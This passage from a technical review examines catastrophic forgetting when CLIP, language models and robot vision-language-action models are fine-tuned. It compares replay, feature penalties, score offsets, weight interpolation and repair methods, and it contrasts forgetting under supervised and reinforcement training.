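- The original CLIP is a better model to match than the one from just before the current round. Matching the more recent model lowered Transfer by 2.9 points, presumably because it had already drifted.

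A simple penalty on the distance between feature vectors did badly in the same tests, scoring 47.6% on Transfer. LDIFS also penalises feature distance and succeeded, but the two experiments are not directly comparable, because LDIFS uses features from several layers and Mukhoti and colleagues mostly judged it by linear probes. In their three-task sequence, average linear-probe accuracy on six other datasets fell by 2.8 points with ZSCL and rose by 0.1 with LDIFS.

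### What has improved since 2023

Papers still use the same eleven-dataset benchmark, so methods can be compared over time. The table uses the benchmark's second, random order of datasets. The first column of figures gives the Transfer score after training on full datasets. The second gives accuracy averaged over all datasets and all stages in a version with five training images per class. The figures come from Zheng and colleagues and from two 2026 papers, *Enhancing Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models via Dynamic Prefix Weighting* and *Decomposing and Composing*.

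| Method | Transfer, full datasets | Average accuracy, five images per class |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 65.4 | 65.3 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 46.6 | 49.0 |
| LwF | 53.2 | 54.7 |
| VR-LwF | 53.1 | 60.1 |
| ZSCL (2023) | 64.2 | 67.6 |
| GIFT (2025) | 65.9 | 69.6 |
| Dynamic Prefix Weighting (2026) | 65.7 | not reported |
| Decomposing and Composing (2026) | not reported | 71.9 |

GIFT uses generated images, so it doesn't need the outside dataset that ZSCL does. With full datasets, its Transfer score is slightly above that of the original CLIP, which leaves little to gain by this measure. In the harder five-image version, *DIMoE-Adapters* (2026) reports a Transfer score of 62.8% for ZSCL, with accuracy on satellite images falling from 54.9% to 43.2%.

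The 2026 methods in the table add small trainable parts to CLIP and leave most of its weights unchanged. *TASSO* (2026), which optimises each task in its own subspace, reports an average zero-shot loss of 0.47%, compared with about 2% for the closest competitors and 21.15% for plain fine-tuning. Outside data still seem to help methods that change the main weights. *Continual Learning with Vision-Language Models via Semantic-Geometry Preservation* (2026) tests a penalty that needs no such data, which scored higher than fine-tuning with a plain weight penalty but lower than ZSCL and GIFT.

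Huang, Seto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Proxy-FDA* that holding every feature vector in place is too strict and preserves only a limited range of concepts. Their penalty instead keeps each image's nearest neighbours close to it and other images further away. They report much less forgetting than with LDIFS over ten target tasks. Like CKA, the penalty doesn't change if all the image vectors rotate together, so it protects linear-probe accuracy more directly than zero-shot accuracy.

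### Replay in language models

The clearest evidence on replay comes from text. A language model can generate its own replay data, because its samples resemble what it was trained on. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, compare the model's predictions on replayed text before and after fine-tuning, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$L_{\text{keep}} = \sum_w p^{\text{old}}(w)\,\log\frac{p^{\text{old}}(w)}{p^{\text{new}}(w)}$$

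The sum runs over all possible next words (or word fragments), and the loss averages it over the replayed text. The loss is zero if the predictions are the same. It differs from the LwF loss only by a constant, so the main novelty is the data.

In one experiment, a 205-million-parameter model was pretrained on 30 billion tokens of general text and fine-tuned on 10 million tokens of mathematics. The model forgot least with the KL penalty, and its own samples worked as well as the real pretraining data. LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more, unlike in most CLIP experiments.

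Marek and colleagues also fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter version of Llama, a chat model from Meta, on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. To obtain replay data, they gave the model only the start-of-text marker and let it write. The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge, both with these samples and with another model's pretraining data. But ordinary training on the other model's data caused more forgetting than no replay. They suggest that this training makes the model learn another new kind of text, whereas the KL penalty only keeps its predictions the same.

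This matters for the OpenCLIP guide's advice to mix general data into the training set. Public image-caption pairs are substitutes for CLIP's pretraining data, and ordinary training on them could itself cause some drift. If the result carries over, it would be safer to train the model to match the original CLIP's outputs on those pairs, as ZSCL does.

Replay can't prevent forgetting if the model has no spare capacity for new information. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, about 17,000 per parameter, and then fine-tuned it on Spanish. Even with replay, every improvement in Spanish made its English worse. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English. Larger models also forgot less at the same pretraining loss, although replay made a bigger difference than size. Nobody has measured how much spare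 capacity CLIP has, but larger CLIP models forgot less in Mukhoti and colleagues' benchmark, which is consistent with a capacity limit.

Replay also let the model train at a high learning rate and reach the same target loss much sooner, with little forgetting. Without replay, lowering the rate reduced forgetting only up to a point, after which it just made training longer. Most of these experiments used models of up to 46 million parameters.

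### Limits on small datasets

A one-shot run on EuroSAT uses ten satellite images, far fewer than any dataset in the LDIFS benchmark, and a penalty computed on them may not reveal which features matter for recognising furniture. Huang, Seto and colleagues make a similar point about their own penalty, which they supplement with artificial feature vectors built from the training images. Judging by the ZSCL experiments, a simpler precaution would be to compute the penalty on about a thousand varied public images, with random sentences or captions as the texts.

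Choosing the strength of the penalty is harder. Mukhoti and colleagues tried seven values of $\lambda$ between 0.01 and 100 for LDIFS and picked the one with the best validation accuracy on the target task, which was generally 10. This worked because a fairly strong penalty didn't hurt target accuracy. But as with learning rates, choosing by target accuracy ignores lost accuracy on other tasks. Mukhoti and colleagues list this as an open problem, and Ypsilantis and colleagues criticise the practice, proposing to validate on both the target task's validation set and a held-out part of ImageNet. Ding and colleagues also chose $\lambda$ by the average of target and zero-shot accuracy, using 160 ImageNet classes that were not in the final test.

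A penalty can also target the wrong quantity. In the April 2026 study, Xia tried two penalties meant to keep CLIP's attention from narrowing during full fine-tuning on EuroSAT. They broadened attention by less than 1% and lowered target accuracy by up to 0.3 points. In a block-by-block comparison, neither effect on attention was statistically significant after correction for testing several penalties ($p = 0.22$ and $0.12$), though a separate comparison of three runs each gave much smaller $p$-values. Xia did not report whether the penalties preserved zero-shot accuracy, and the later study found that attention is a poor guide to forgetting.

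## Is the lost knowledge erased, and can it be recovered after training?

Fine-tuning hides some of CLIP's abilities and damages others. Sometimes the features still separate the old classes and only the scores favour the new ones, so adding a constant to the old classes' scores recovers much of the accuracy. When the features no longer match the text vectors, or no longer separate the classes, the practical repairs use the original weights. The simplest is to average them with the fine-tuned weights, which more than doubled retention on EuroSAT but lowered target accuracy by about three points.

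### Adding a constant to the scores

When Mai and colleagues fine-tuned a model on half of a dataset's classes, its accuracy on the other half fell, although it could still tell those classes apart. To test the features without the classification head, they averaged the feature vectors of held-out images for each class and assigned each test image to the class with the nearest average. After they fine-tuned CLIP on five of EuroSAT's ten land types, its accuracy with the head on the other five fell from 20.3% to 1.2%. Its nearest-average accuracy on those five, with all ten types as candidates, rose from 77.9% to 87.5%.

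Their correction adds the same number $\gamma$ to the score $s_c$ of every absent class:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_c\,\big(s_c(x) + \gamma\cdot \mathbb{1}[c\ \text{absent from training}]\big)$$

The next table uses made-up scores for a model that trained on forests and rivers and must also recognise highways and pastures.

| Image shows | Forest | River | Highway | Pasture | Answer | Answer with γ = 5 |
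|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | 25 | 30 | 22 | 18 | river | river (30 against 27) |
| Highway | 22 | 27 | 23 | 20 | river | highway (28 against 27) |
| Pasture | 24 | 21 | 23 | 22 | forest | highway (28 against 27) |

Any constant above 4 corrects the prediction for the highway image, but one above 8 makes the prediction for the river image wrong. No constant corrects the prediction for the pasture image, because the model ranks two absent classes in the wrong order and the constant raises both their scores equally.

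The right constant is hard to find without images of the absent classes. Mai and colleagues tried two ways to estimate it from the training images. The first measures how much higher the wrong trained classes score than the absent classes, averaged over all training images. For the river image above, the wrong trained class (forest) scores 25 and the absent classes average 20, so the gap is 5. The second holds out some training classes, fine-tunes without them and picks the constant that balances accuracy between those classes and the rest. The table gives accuracy in per cent for CLIP on eight datasets and for a ResNet-50 on sketches and other renditions of ImageNet classes.

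| | CLIP: trained classes | CLIP: absent | CLIP: all | ResNet-50: trained classes | ResNet-50: absent | ResNet-50: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.3 | 57.4 | 58.3 | 23.5 | 23.8 | 23.6 |
| Fine-tuned | 86.4 | 39.1 | 62.8 | 81.3 | 3.5 | 43.3 |
| Constant from the score gap | 85.3 | 48.2 | 66.8 | 80.3 | 30.5 | 55.9 |
| Constant from pretend-absent classes | 47.1 | 67.8 | 57.4 | 60.1 | 54.0 | 57.1 |
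| Constant chosen on the test images | 75.6 | 62.8 | 69.3 | 73.6 | 47.6 | 60.8 |

For CLIP, the score-gap method recovered half of the loss on the absent classes and lost about one point on the trained ones. The second method overshot and left CLIP slightly worse overall than before fine-tuning. The last row is an upper bound, since nobody could choose the constant that way in practice.

How much can be recovered also depends on the optimiser. Mai and colleagues plotted accuracy on trained classes against accuracy on absent classes for every possible constant and measured the area under the curve. On 65 kinds of household and office objects, a ResNet-50 had an area of 0.50 before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning with SGD, the area was between 0.57 and 0.63 across a thousandfold range of learning rates. With Adam and four other adaptive optimisers, it never exceeded 0.09 at ten times the default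 learning rate, though most of them matched SGD at a hundredth of the default. A constant can therefore restore accuracy on absent classes after gentle fine-tuning, but after aggressive fine-tuning with Adam there may be little left to recover. The CLIP runs in the table were gentle, using SGD at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$.

Other conditions weakened the result:

- **Narrow training classes.** Training on only the dogs among ImageNet's sketched classes raised the area by 0.12, compared with 0.27 for the same number of random classes.
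- **Very small datasets.** On textures (920 training images) and flowers (510), the two smallest sets, accuracy in choosing among the absent classes alone fell by about three points.
- **Training images unlike later ones.** On wildlife photographs from a new camera location, where the training images covered only an initial period such as the first month, the same accuracy fell from 33.9% to 27.3%.
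- **A frozen head.** If the head can't lower the absent classes' scores, the features have to change instead. On the ImageNet renditions, the nearest-average test on absent classes gave 36.3% with a frozen head and 50.5% with a trained one.

### Losses that no constant can repair

Shifting the scores of all candidate classes by the same amount can't change the model's answer, so the correction works only when the candidates include both trained and absent classes. It can't undo the drop to about 4% accuracy on CIFAR-100 in Xia's traffic-sign runs, which must have another cause.

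One possible cause of the loss is misalignment between image and text vectors, which a new linear probe can fix because it learns the classes' new positions. Misalignment accounted for most of the loss on aerial scenes after fine-tuning on EuroSAT, since the drop was 28 points zero-shot but only 2 points by linear probe (ΔLP).

Other losses are in the features themselves. In the benchmark by Mukhoti and colleagues, fine-tuning on traffic signs lowered linear-probe accuracy on CIFAR-100 by almost 20 points, and adjusting scores or text vectors can't fully reverse that loss. Some of the knowledge may still remain in earlier layers, because a linear probe measures only what a linear classifier can use from the encoder's final features.

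Methods that reuse the original weights also can't show whether fine-tuning erased the knowledge. If averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original CLIP weights restores an ability, that ability may have come from the original weights.

### Averaging the old and new weights

Weight interpolation takes the pretrained weights $\theta_0$ and the fine-tuned weights $\theta_1$ and mixes them:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

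The result is a single model of the original size, so it takes no extra compute to run, and testing another value of $\alpha$ requires no new training. With LoRA, interpolation means multiplying the adapter's added term by $\alpha$, since $(1-\alpha)W + \alpha(W + \tfrac{\alpha'}{r}BA) = W + \alpha\,\tfrac{\alpha'}{r}BA$, where $\alpha'$ is LoRA's own scaling constant. Any other trained weights must be interpolated as well.

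A compromise between two models can do well at both tasks because classification depends only on which score is highest. In the cat example from the first section, fine-tuning lowered the photograph's similarity with the cat sentence from 0.27 to 0.24, just below the 0.25 for the dog sentence. If the similarity changes evenly along the path, it is 0.255 halfway, and the answer is "cat" again. Similarly, if fine-tuning moved a target image's scores well past the point where the right answer took the lead, the model halfway back will still classify that image correctly.

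A deep network may not change so evenly. Averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starts typically produces a network that does no better than guessing, because the loss rises steeply between them. Averaging works when the loss stays low along the straight line between the two sets of weights, a property called linear mode connectivity. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), this is common when two models share the early part of their training, or when the units of one network have been reordered to match the other. A fine-tuned model shares its early training with the pretrained model because it starts from the pretrained weights.

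Mrabah and colleagues found such low-loss paths in few-shot training with SGD. They fine-tuned CLIP on different random samples of the same dataset and measured the loss along the straight lines between the resulting models. The loss showed no barrier on any of the three datasets they tried, on either the full training set or the test set. They measured loss only on the target task, and a path with low loss on that task can still have high loss on others.

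Wortsman and colleagues introduced interpolation for CLIP in 2021 as WiSE-FT. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the averaged model scored 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on the five shifted versions, compared with 86.2% and 68.6% for the fine-tuned model alone. It also beat the original CLIP on both measures. On ImageNet-A, where fine-tuning had done the most damage, interpolation brought accuracy back up from 65.4% to 79.9%. It also made the choice of learning rate much less risky. Even at $3\cdot10^{-5}$, where ordinary fine-tuning did badly on shifted images, the averaged model did well on both ImageNet and the shifted versions.

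Those shifted images show ImageNet's own classes. *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) tests whether interpolation also preserves other tasks. Its method, PAINT, keeps the text vectors fixed as the head, fine-tunes the image encoder and picks the $\alpha$ with the best average validation accuracy on the target task and one task to be preserved, usually ImageNet. The paper applies it to ViT-L/14 on nine tasks where CLIP was weak, including textures, satellite images and traffic signs, with 2,000 steps of AdamW at $10^{-5}$. Accuracy rose by 15 to 60 points on the target tasks and fell by less than one point on ImageNet.

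Replacing ImageNet with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Food-101 or STL-10 as the second task gave similar values of $\alpha$. Larger models were easier to patch, partly because fine-tuning changed their weights and features less. CLIP models with ResNet encoders benefited less from patching than vision transformers of similar size. When Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on the nine tasks one after another, its average accuracy over target and preserved tasks was 4.6 points lower than the original CLIP's. When they also interpolated after each task, it was 11 points higher.

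They also compared interpolation with early stopping, lower learning rates and a penalty on moving the weights. Varying $\alpha$ reproduced the trade-offs of all three. Interpolation needs one training run in total, while the other methods need a new run for each setting.

In Xia's 2026 small-dataset experiments on EuroSAT, averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned weights equally raised retention on CIFAR-100 from 43.9% to 90.8%. Accuracy on EuroSAT was 94.5%, compared with about 97% for full fine-tuning. LoRA did about as well, with 86.4% retention and 95.2% accuracy. Xia reports averaging results only for EuroSAT. On traffic signs, where retention was 7.0%, the weights had moved further, and it is unclear how much averaging would recover.

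The evidence from language models is mixed. *Thomson* (2026) continued the pretraining of a finished model on new material, and merging the result with the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the general ability that the model had lost. *CapTrack* (2026) tested several ways of merging an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a version fine-tuned on legal text. With every method, a larger share of the fine-tuned model improved the legal scores and weakened the other scores.

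### Continuing to train

If the pretrained weights $w_1$ and the fine-tuned weights $w_2$ are too far apart to average directly, one can search for a third set of weights $w$ that connects well to both. *MERGETUNE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this by training further after fine-tuning. Ideally, the pretraining loss is low all along the line from $w$ to $w_1$, and the target loss is low all along the line from $w$ to $w_2$.

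The first condition would require CLIP's private pretraining data, so they approximate it. Near $w_1$ the pretraining loss should be close to a minimum, which makes its gradient roughly zero. If the loss also curves equally in all directions, its increase is proportional to the squared distance from $w_1$. The training loss then becomes

$$L(w) = L_{\text{target}}(w) + \lambda\lVert w-w_1\rVert^2 + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\big[L_{\text{target}}(w_2+\alpha(w-w_2))\big]$$

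The middle term has the same form as L2-SP. The assumption of equal curvature is crude because some weights matter more than others, which EWC was designed to account for. For prompt methods such as CoOp, $w$ stands for the class text vectors that the learned prompt produces.

The table shows results on the usual split-class test, averaged over eleven datasets. TIES and DARE are older methods that merge models by fixed rules, without training. KgCoOp is an earlier prompt method that penalises distance from the original text vectors during the first round of training.

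| | Trained classes | Untrained classes | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 69.3 | 74.2 | 71.7 |
| CoOp | 82.7 | 63.2 | 71.7 |
| CoOp merged with CLIP by TIES | 67.0 | 65.7 | 66.3 |
| CoOp merged with CLIP by DARE | 75.9 | 66.0 | 70.6 |
| CoOp, then MERGETUNE | 80.8 | 74.0 | 77.2 |
| KgCoOp | 80.7 | 73.6 | 77.0 |

MERGETUNE recovered nearly all of the 11 points that CoOp had lost on untrained classes and lost 1.9 points on the trained ones. But KgCoOp, which is equivalent to MERGETUNE for prompts when $\beta = 0$, does almost as well. Most of the recovery therefore seems to come from the pull towards the original text vectors, and someone who can still change the first round of training could include that pull from the start. Applying MERGETUNE after KgCoOp added one more point to the harmonic mean.

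The gain over simple averaging is modest as well. The original CLIP ViT-B/16 averaged 58.4% accuracy on five shifted test sets, and full fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered this to 53.7%. Averaging the weights raised it to 60.6%, while MERGETUNE raised it to 62.3%. The paper also tests unrelated datasets, but only after few-shot training on ImageNet. On those datasets, CoOp had lost 1.4 points on average, and MERGETUNE ended 0.6 points above the original CLIP. These tests don't cover recovery after training on a single narrow subject, which is a harder problem.

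### Repairing a language model from outside

HyperRepair leaves the fine-tuned weights alone and adds a correction that switches itself off on the target task. In Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *HYPERREPAIR*, a small side network reads the hidden states of a fine-tuned language model and computes a correction $h^{\text{side}}$ to the final one:

$$h^{\text{repaired}} = h + \lambda(x)\,h^{\text{side}}$$

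The gate $\lambda(x)$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the prompt $x$. Training pushes it towards 1 for general prompts and towards 0 for prompts from the fine-tuning domain, so the model answers the latter as if it had not been repaired. The side network has about 10 million parameters, 0.13% of the model.

Training a new repair for every fine-tuned model would take a lot of computation, so a second network, the hypernetwork, generates the side network's weights. Its input is a "fingerprint" of the damage: how far each layer's hidden states have moved, on average, from the original model's on 150 general prompts. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on twelve datasets. For each base model, they trained the hypernetwork on repairs for nine of the resulting models, then used it to repair the other three. The table gives the average over 15 general benchmarks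 and the three repaired models. The "fine-tuned" row was calculated from the individual scores.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.3 | 57.1 |
| Fine-tuned | 54.0 | 45.3 |
| Best competing method | 57.0 | 48.7 |
| HyperRepair | 61.2 | 51.2 |

Tang and colleagues report that models repaired with HyperRepair reached 93.4% of the original general score and kept 99.5% of the fine-tuned models' domain score. Without repair, the fine-tuned models had about 82% of the original general score. HyperRepair recovered about three quarters of the loss in general score in Qwen and half of it in Llama.

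Recovery was least complete on tasks where the model had to write out an answer. After fine-tuning on contract clauses, Qwen's score on the mathematics benchmark MATH fell from 39.3 to 3.6, and the repair brought it back to 39.4. But its score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 56.1 to 22.0 and recovered only to 34.8.

The MATH result is good evidence that the ability was hidden rather than erased. A side network of 10 million parameters could hardly contain the mathematics, so the frozen model must still have held most of what it needed. Some of the improvement on other tests is probably new learning, because the repairs were trained on labelled general examples. One multiple-choice score was 70.4 after repair, compared with 51.4 in the original Qwen, so recovery alone cannot explain it.

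### What each method needs

| Method | Original weights | Data | What the user must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant added to scores | no | the target task's training images | which classes were in the training set |
| New linear probe | no | labelled images for every task to recover | which task an image belongs to |
| Weight interpolation | yes | none at $\alpha=0.5$; validation images from the target and another task to tune it | nothing |
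| MERGETUNE | yes | the target task's training images | nothing |
| HyperRepair | yes | 150 unlabelled general prompts; to build the hypernetwork, repaired models from the same base and labelled general examples | nothing, since the gate decides |

Wortsman and colleagues recommend $\alpha = 0.5$ when there is no basis for choosing another value. This default makes interpolation the easiest method to try for someone with a few hundred photographs and no labelled data from other tasks.

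Anyone who still has the original weights can also keep both models, using the fine-tuned CLIP for the target task and the original for everything else. This loses nothing, but a person or program has to choose a model for each image. Searching a mixed collection is also harder because similarity scores from the two models aren't directly comparable. Interpolation avoids both problems by producing one model, but it lowers the target-task score by a few points.

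## Do vision-language models that generate text or robot actions forget in the same way?

Models that generate text or robot actions forget for the same basic reason as CLIP, since all their answers depend on shared weights, but they can also stop giving valid answers. CLIP always picks one of the classes a user offers, so even a badly damaged CLIP does about as well as guessing. A model that composes its own reply can score zero because it no longer writes anything that counts as an answer, even if it still recognises what is in the picture. LLaVA showed this problem to some extent after training on digits.

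### A score below chance

The most extreme forgetting occurs in robotics. Developers make a vision-language-action model by training a vision-language model on recordings of robots at work until it can produce a robot's next movement from a camera image and an instruction.

In *TwinBrainVLA*, Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen3-VL-4B, on robot data alone and on robot data mixed one to one with general questions about images. One of their four tests, POPE, asks yes-or-no questions about whether a named object is in a picture. Qwen3-VL's POPE score fell from 88.87% to 0.04% after training on robot data alone. Mixing in the image questions did not prevent the decline, though Yu and colleagues say it made the decline less severe. Their standard run takes 40,000 steps of AdamW at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, with 256 examples per step, or about ten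 million examples in all.

A score of 0.04% is too low to be a measure of eyesight. In POPE's standard form, half of the right answers are "yes", so a blind model that guesses gets about 50%. If the score is plain accuracy, a model that still answered "yes" or "no" would have to be wrong almost every time, and one could then get 99.96% by reversing its answers. It is far more likely that the model had stopped giving yes-or-no answers. Researchers also often report POPE as an F1 score, which counts only the "yes" answers:

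$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of correct "yes" answers, $FP$ the number of wrong "yes" answers and $FN$ the number of times the model missed an object that was present. A model that always writes "yes" scores 67%, and one that always writes "no" scores zero. Under either reading, the model's answers had collapsed, and the score doesn't show whether it could still see the objects. Yu and colleagues conclude that robot training overwrites the features the model needs for such questions. That may be true, but testing it would require comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word, even when another word is more likely.

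The design of these robots may explain why the habit disappears. A separate network turns the model's internal features into movements, and the training loss depends only on those movements. The loss doesn't reward keeping the features usable by the model's own word-predicting layer, so the features and that layer can drift apart, much as CLIP's image vectors drift away from its text vectors. This doesn't explain why the mixed training also failed, since half of that data did reward written answers.

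Yu and colleagues' solution is to run two copies of the model. One stays frozen, and the other trains on robot data and can use the frozen copy's features at every layer. On four simulated tasks in unfamiliar surroundings, this raised Qwen3-VL's average success rate from 55.2% to 64.5%. When they trained both copies, the rate was only 58.8%, so the abilities preserved by freezing seem to help with the robot tasks. This method requires storing and running a second model.

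### Words without sentences

*Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly what survives fine-tuning. It compares PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, with π0-FAST and π0.5, two robot models that other groups had made from it. VQAv2 tests how well a model answers general questions about images. ROUGE-L, the caption score, measures how much of a reference caption's wording the model reproduces in order. The last column is the average success rate over three sets of simulated robot tasks.

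| | VQAv2 | Captions | Robot tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 53.8 | 33.6 | 0.0 |
| π0-FAST | 9.9 | 1.2 | 80.0 |
| π0.5 | 8.2 | 9.4 | 91.3 |
| PaliGemma and π0-FAST, equal average | 21.7 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| PaliGemma and π0.5, one learned share per layer | 38.2 | 28.1 | 4.3 |
| PaliGemma and π0-FAST, learned merge | 28.9 | 18.6 | 71.4 |
| PaliGemma and π0.5, learned merge | 48.7 | 29.5 | 90.2 |

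When asked to describe a scene, π0.5 produced relevant fragments such as "Kitchen pan" and "Robot" but no coherent sentences. It scored 8.2% on written questions, yet it completed more than nine in ten robot tasks, many of which involve finding a named object among others. It could evidently still tell objects apart, at least in these simulated scenes. Its developers had also mixed language tasks into its training, so Yu and colleagues' result with mixed data is not an isolated case.

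Weight averaging, which worked well for CLIP, failed here. An equal average of PaliGemma and π0-FAST completed no robot tasks. With 90% of the weight on the robot model, success was between 5% and 17%, and VQAv2 accuracy was no better than the robot model's. Presumably robot training had moved the weights too far for averaging to work.

The learned merge is more selective. For each layer, Aissi and colleagues split the difference between the two models' weights into separate directions by singular value decomposition, then learned how much of each direction to keep:

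$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{original}} + \sum_k \alpha_k\,\sigma_k u_k v_k^\top, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_k \le 1$$

Setting every $\alpha_k$ to 0 gives PaliGemma, and setting every $\alpha_k$ to 1 gives the robot model. Learning the $\alpha_k$ values requires robot recordings and captions written by the original model. As with CLIP, recovering an ability this way can't show whether the robot model still had it.

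### Movements written as words

Robot training need not cause this much forgetting. In *Actions as Language*, Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) attribute the forgetting to the mismatch between robot data and the internet text and images used in pretraining. Many robot models encode movements with the tokens (word fragments) that the language model is least likely to use. Hancock and colleagues instead described movements in ordinary language, such as moving forward by 4.2 centimetres. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B with LoRA alone, and the model kept over 85% of its original performance on questions about images.

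Before any fine-tuning, Gemma gave the written-out movements a much higher probability than the same movements in rare tokens. The further training has to move the output, the more it must change the weights. Suppose, for illustration, that training has to raise the probability of the right token to 90%, which is a log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, of 2.2. A token that starts at 10% has log-odds of −2.2 and needs to gain 4.4. One that starts at one in a billion has log-odds of −20.7 and needs to gain 22.9, about five times as much.

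The method has limits. It covers only the position of the robot's hand and leaves out rotation, and a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checks after each round of movements whether to try again. The training data were a large public collection of robot recordings, which Gemini had relabelled in words. (Yu and colleagues list this work among methods that mix in general dialogue data and still forget, but Hancock and colleagues used no such data.)

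### Learning by trial and error

All the training described so far has been supervised, meaning the model learns to copy given answers or movements. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In *Simple Recipe Works* (March 2026), Hu, Shim and colleagues found that robot models trained this way on one task after another forgot very little. The three conditions they name are a large pretrained model, LoRA, and on-policy reinforcement learning, which trains only on attempts the current model has just made.

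Hu and colleagues' main model, OpenVLA-OFT, has 7 billion parameters. In one experiment it learned five simulated tasks in turn, with 10,240 attempts at each. Each task was to pick up a black bowl from a different place and put it on a plate. They then removed each condition separately. In the table, forgetting is the average fall in success rate on the first four tasks, from just after the model learned each one to the end of the sequence. The other tasks are five similar ones that the model never practised, on which its success rate began at 51.5%.

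| | Success on the five tasks at the end | Forgetting (points) | Success on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions | 81.2% | 0.3 | 57.1% |
| Supervised training instead | 29.9% | 78.7 | 1.1% |
| Without LoRA | 7.3% | 40.9 | 0.0% |
| A network of 12 million parameters instead | 13.1% | 11.4 | 0.0% |

The supervised run's figures imply that success on each task reached about 90% and later fell to between 10% and 15%. LoRA did not prevent this, just as it had not stopped Qwen2.5-VL from forgetting the eye images when it moved on to pathology slides. The small network's forgetting looks modest only because it had little left to forget. It started at 66.8% and ended at 13.1%.

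Hu and colleagues explain the difference between the two kinds of training by comparing their gradients. Let $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ be the probability that the model chooses action $a$ in situation $s$:

$$\nabla L_{\text{supervised}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{data}}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big], \qquad \nabla J_{\text{RL}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A(s,a)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

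$L$ is a loss to reduce and $J$ an expected reward to increase. The supervised gradient raises the probability of every recorded action, even those that are very unlikely under the model. In the second formula, the actions are sampled from the model itself, and $A$ measures how much better than usual they turned out. Actions that are never sampled contribute nothing to the gradient, so the model's behaviour can change only gradually. This is close to Hancock and colleagues' argument, since both approaches avoid training on outputs that are very unlikely under the model.

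LoRA seems to reduce forgetting by keeping the weight change small and even across layers rather than by keeping its rank low. With a rank of 512 instead of 32, forgetting was still only 0.6 points, although the average effective rank of the weight change (303) was close to that of full fine-tuning (325). Full fine-tuning changed the weights about ten times as much in total, and much more in some layers than in others.

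Forgetting also stayed low over a sequence of 30 tasks and in two other robot models. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), from the same month, reaches a similar conclusion. But Hu and colleagues measured only success at robot tasks. Their models had already been trained on robot tasks, which in other studies removed most of the ability to answer questions, so the lack of further forgetting is little evidence that they kept that ability.

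### Reinforcement learning on newer tasks

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (July 2026) found substantial forgetting under both kinds of training. Luo, Wang and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had understated it by using old datasets, which the model might have seen in pretraining, or a narrow range of tasks. They therefore chose five datasets released in 2025 on which Qwen3-VL did poorly, covering medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter version after training on all five in turn. GRPO and GSPO are standard forms of reinforcement learning, and CPO is the paper's own method. Forgetting is calculated from the published accuracies and defined as in the previous table.

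| | Accuracy just after each task | Accuracy at the end | Forgetting (points) | Average of 11 other test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | | | 59.5 |
| Supervised, all weights | 62.8 | 40.3 | 28.1 | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 13.6 | 53.1 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 17.7 | 50.9 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | 3.0 | 64.3 |

Reinforcement learning caused about half to two thirds as much forgetting as supervised training. This fits the claim that it causes less forgetting, but contradicts the claim that it causes almost none.

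The similarity of the tasks could account for much of the remaining disagreement. Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how far performance on an old task can fall:

$$|\eta(\pi_{\text{old}})-\eta(\pi_{\text{new}})| \;\le\; B\,\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}},\pi_{\text{new}})}$$

Here $\eta$ is the average reward on the old task, $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ is the maximum answer length in tokens, and $\bar D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average change in the model's next-token predictions on the old task's questions. If rewards run from 0 to 1, answers have at most 100 tokens, and the average change is 0.0002, the average reward can fall by at most $\sqrt{50\times0.0002}=0.1$.

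Reinforcement learning keeps the model close to its old behaviour only on the questions it is practising, so it protects an old task if the new one resembles it. Five tasks with the same bowl and plate resemble each other closely, but navigation and financial charts do not. Consistent with this, GRPO's optional penalty on changed predictions, which uses the current task's questions, raised final accuracy from 48.5% to 52.2% in the 4-billion-parameter model but lowered it from 44.3% to 42.3% in the 2-billion-parameter model.

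The models' initial performance also differed. Hu and colleagues deliberately picked tasks at which their model already sometimes succeeded. The navigation questions were much harder for Qwen3-VL, which at first got between 3% and 21% of them right, depending on the prompt. It also forgot these questions the most. With GSPO, its accuracy on them rose to 85.9% but had fallen to 43.2% by the end.

CPO finds the weights that moved most during earlier tasks and penalises further movement in them. It produced the least forgetting and a higher average on the other tests than the original model. Penalising movement in an equally large random set of weights barely helped.

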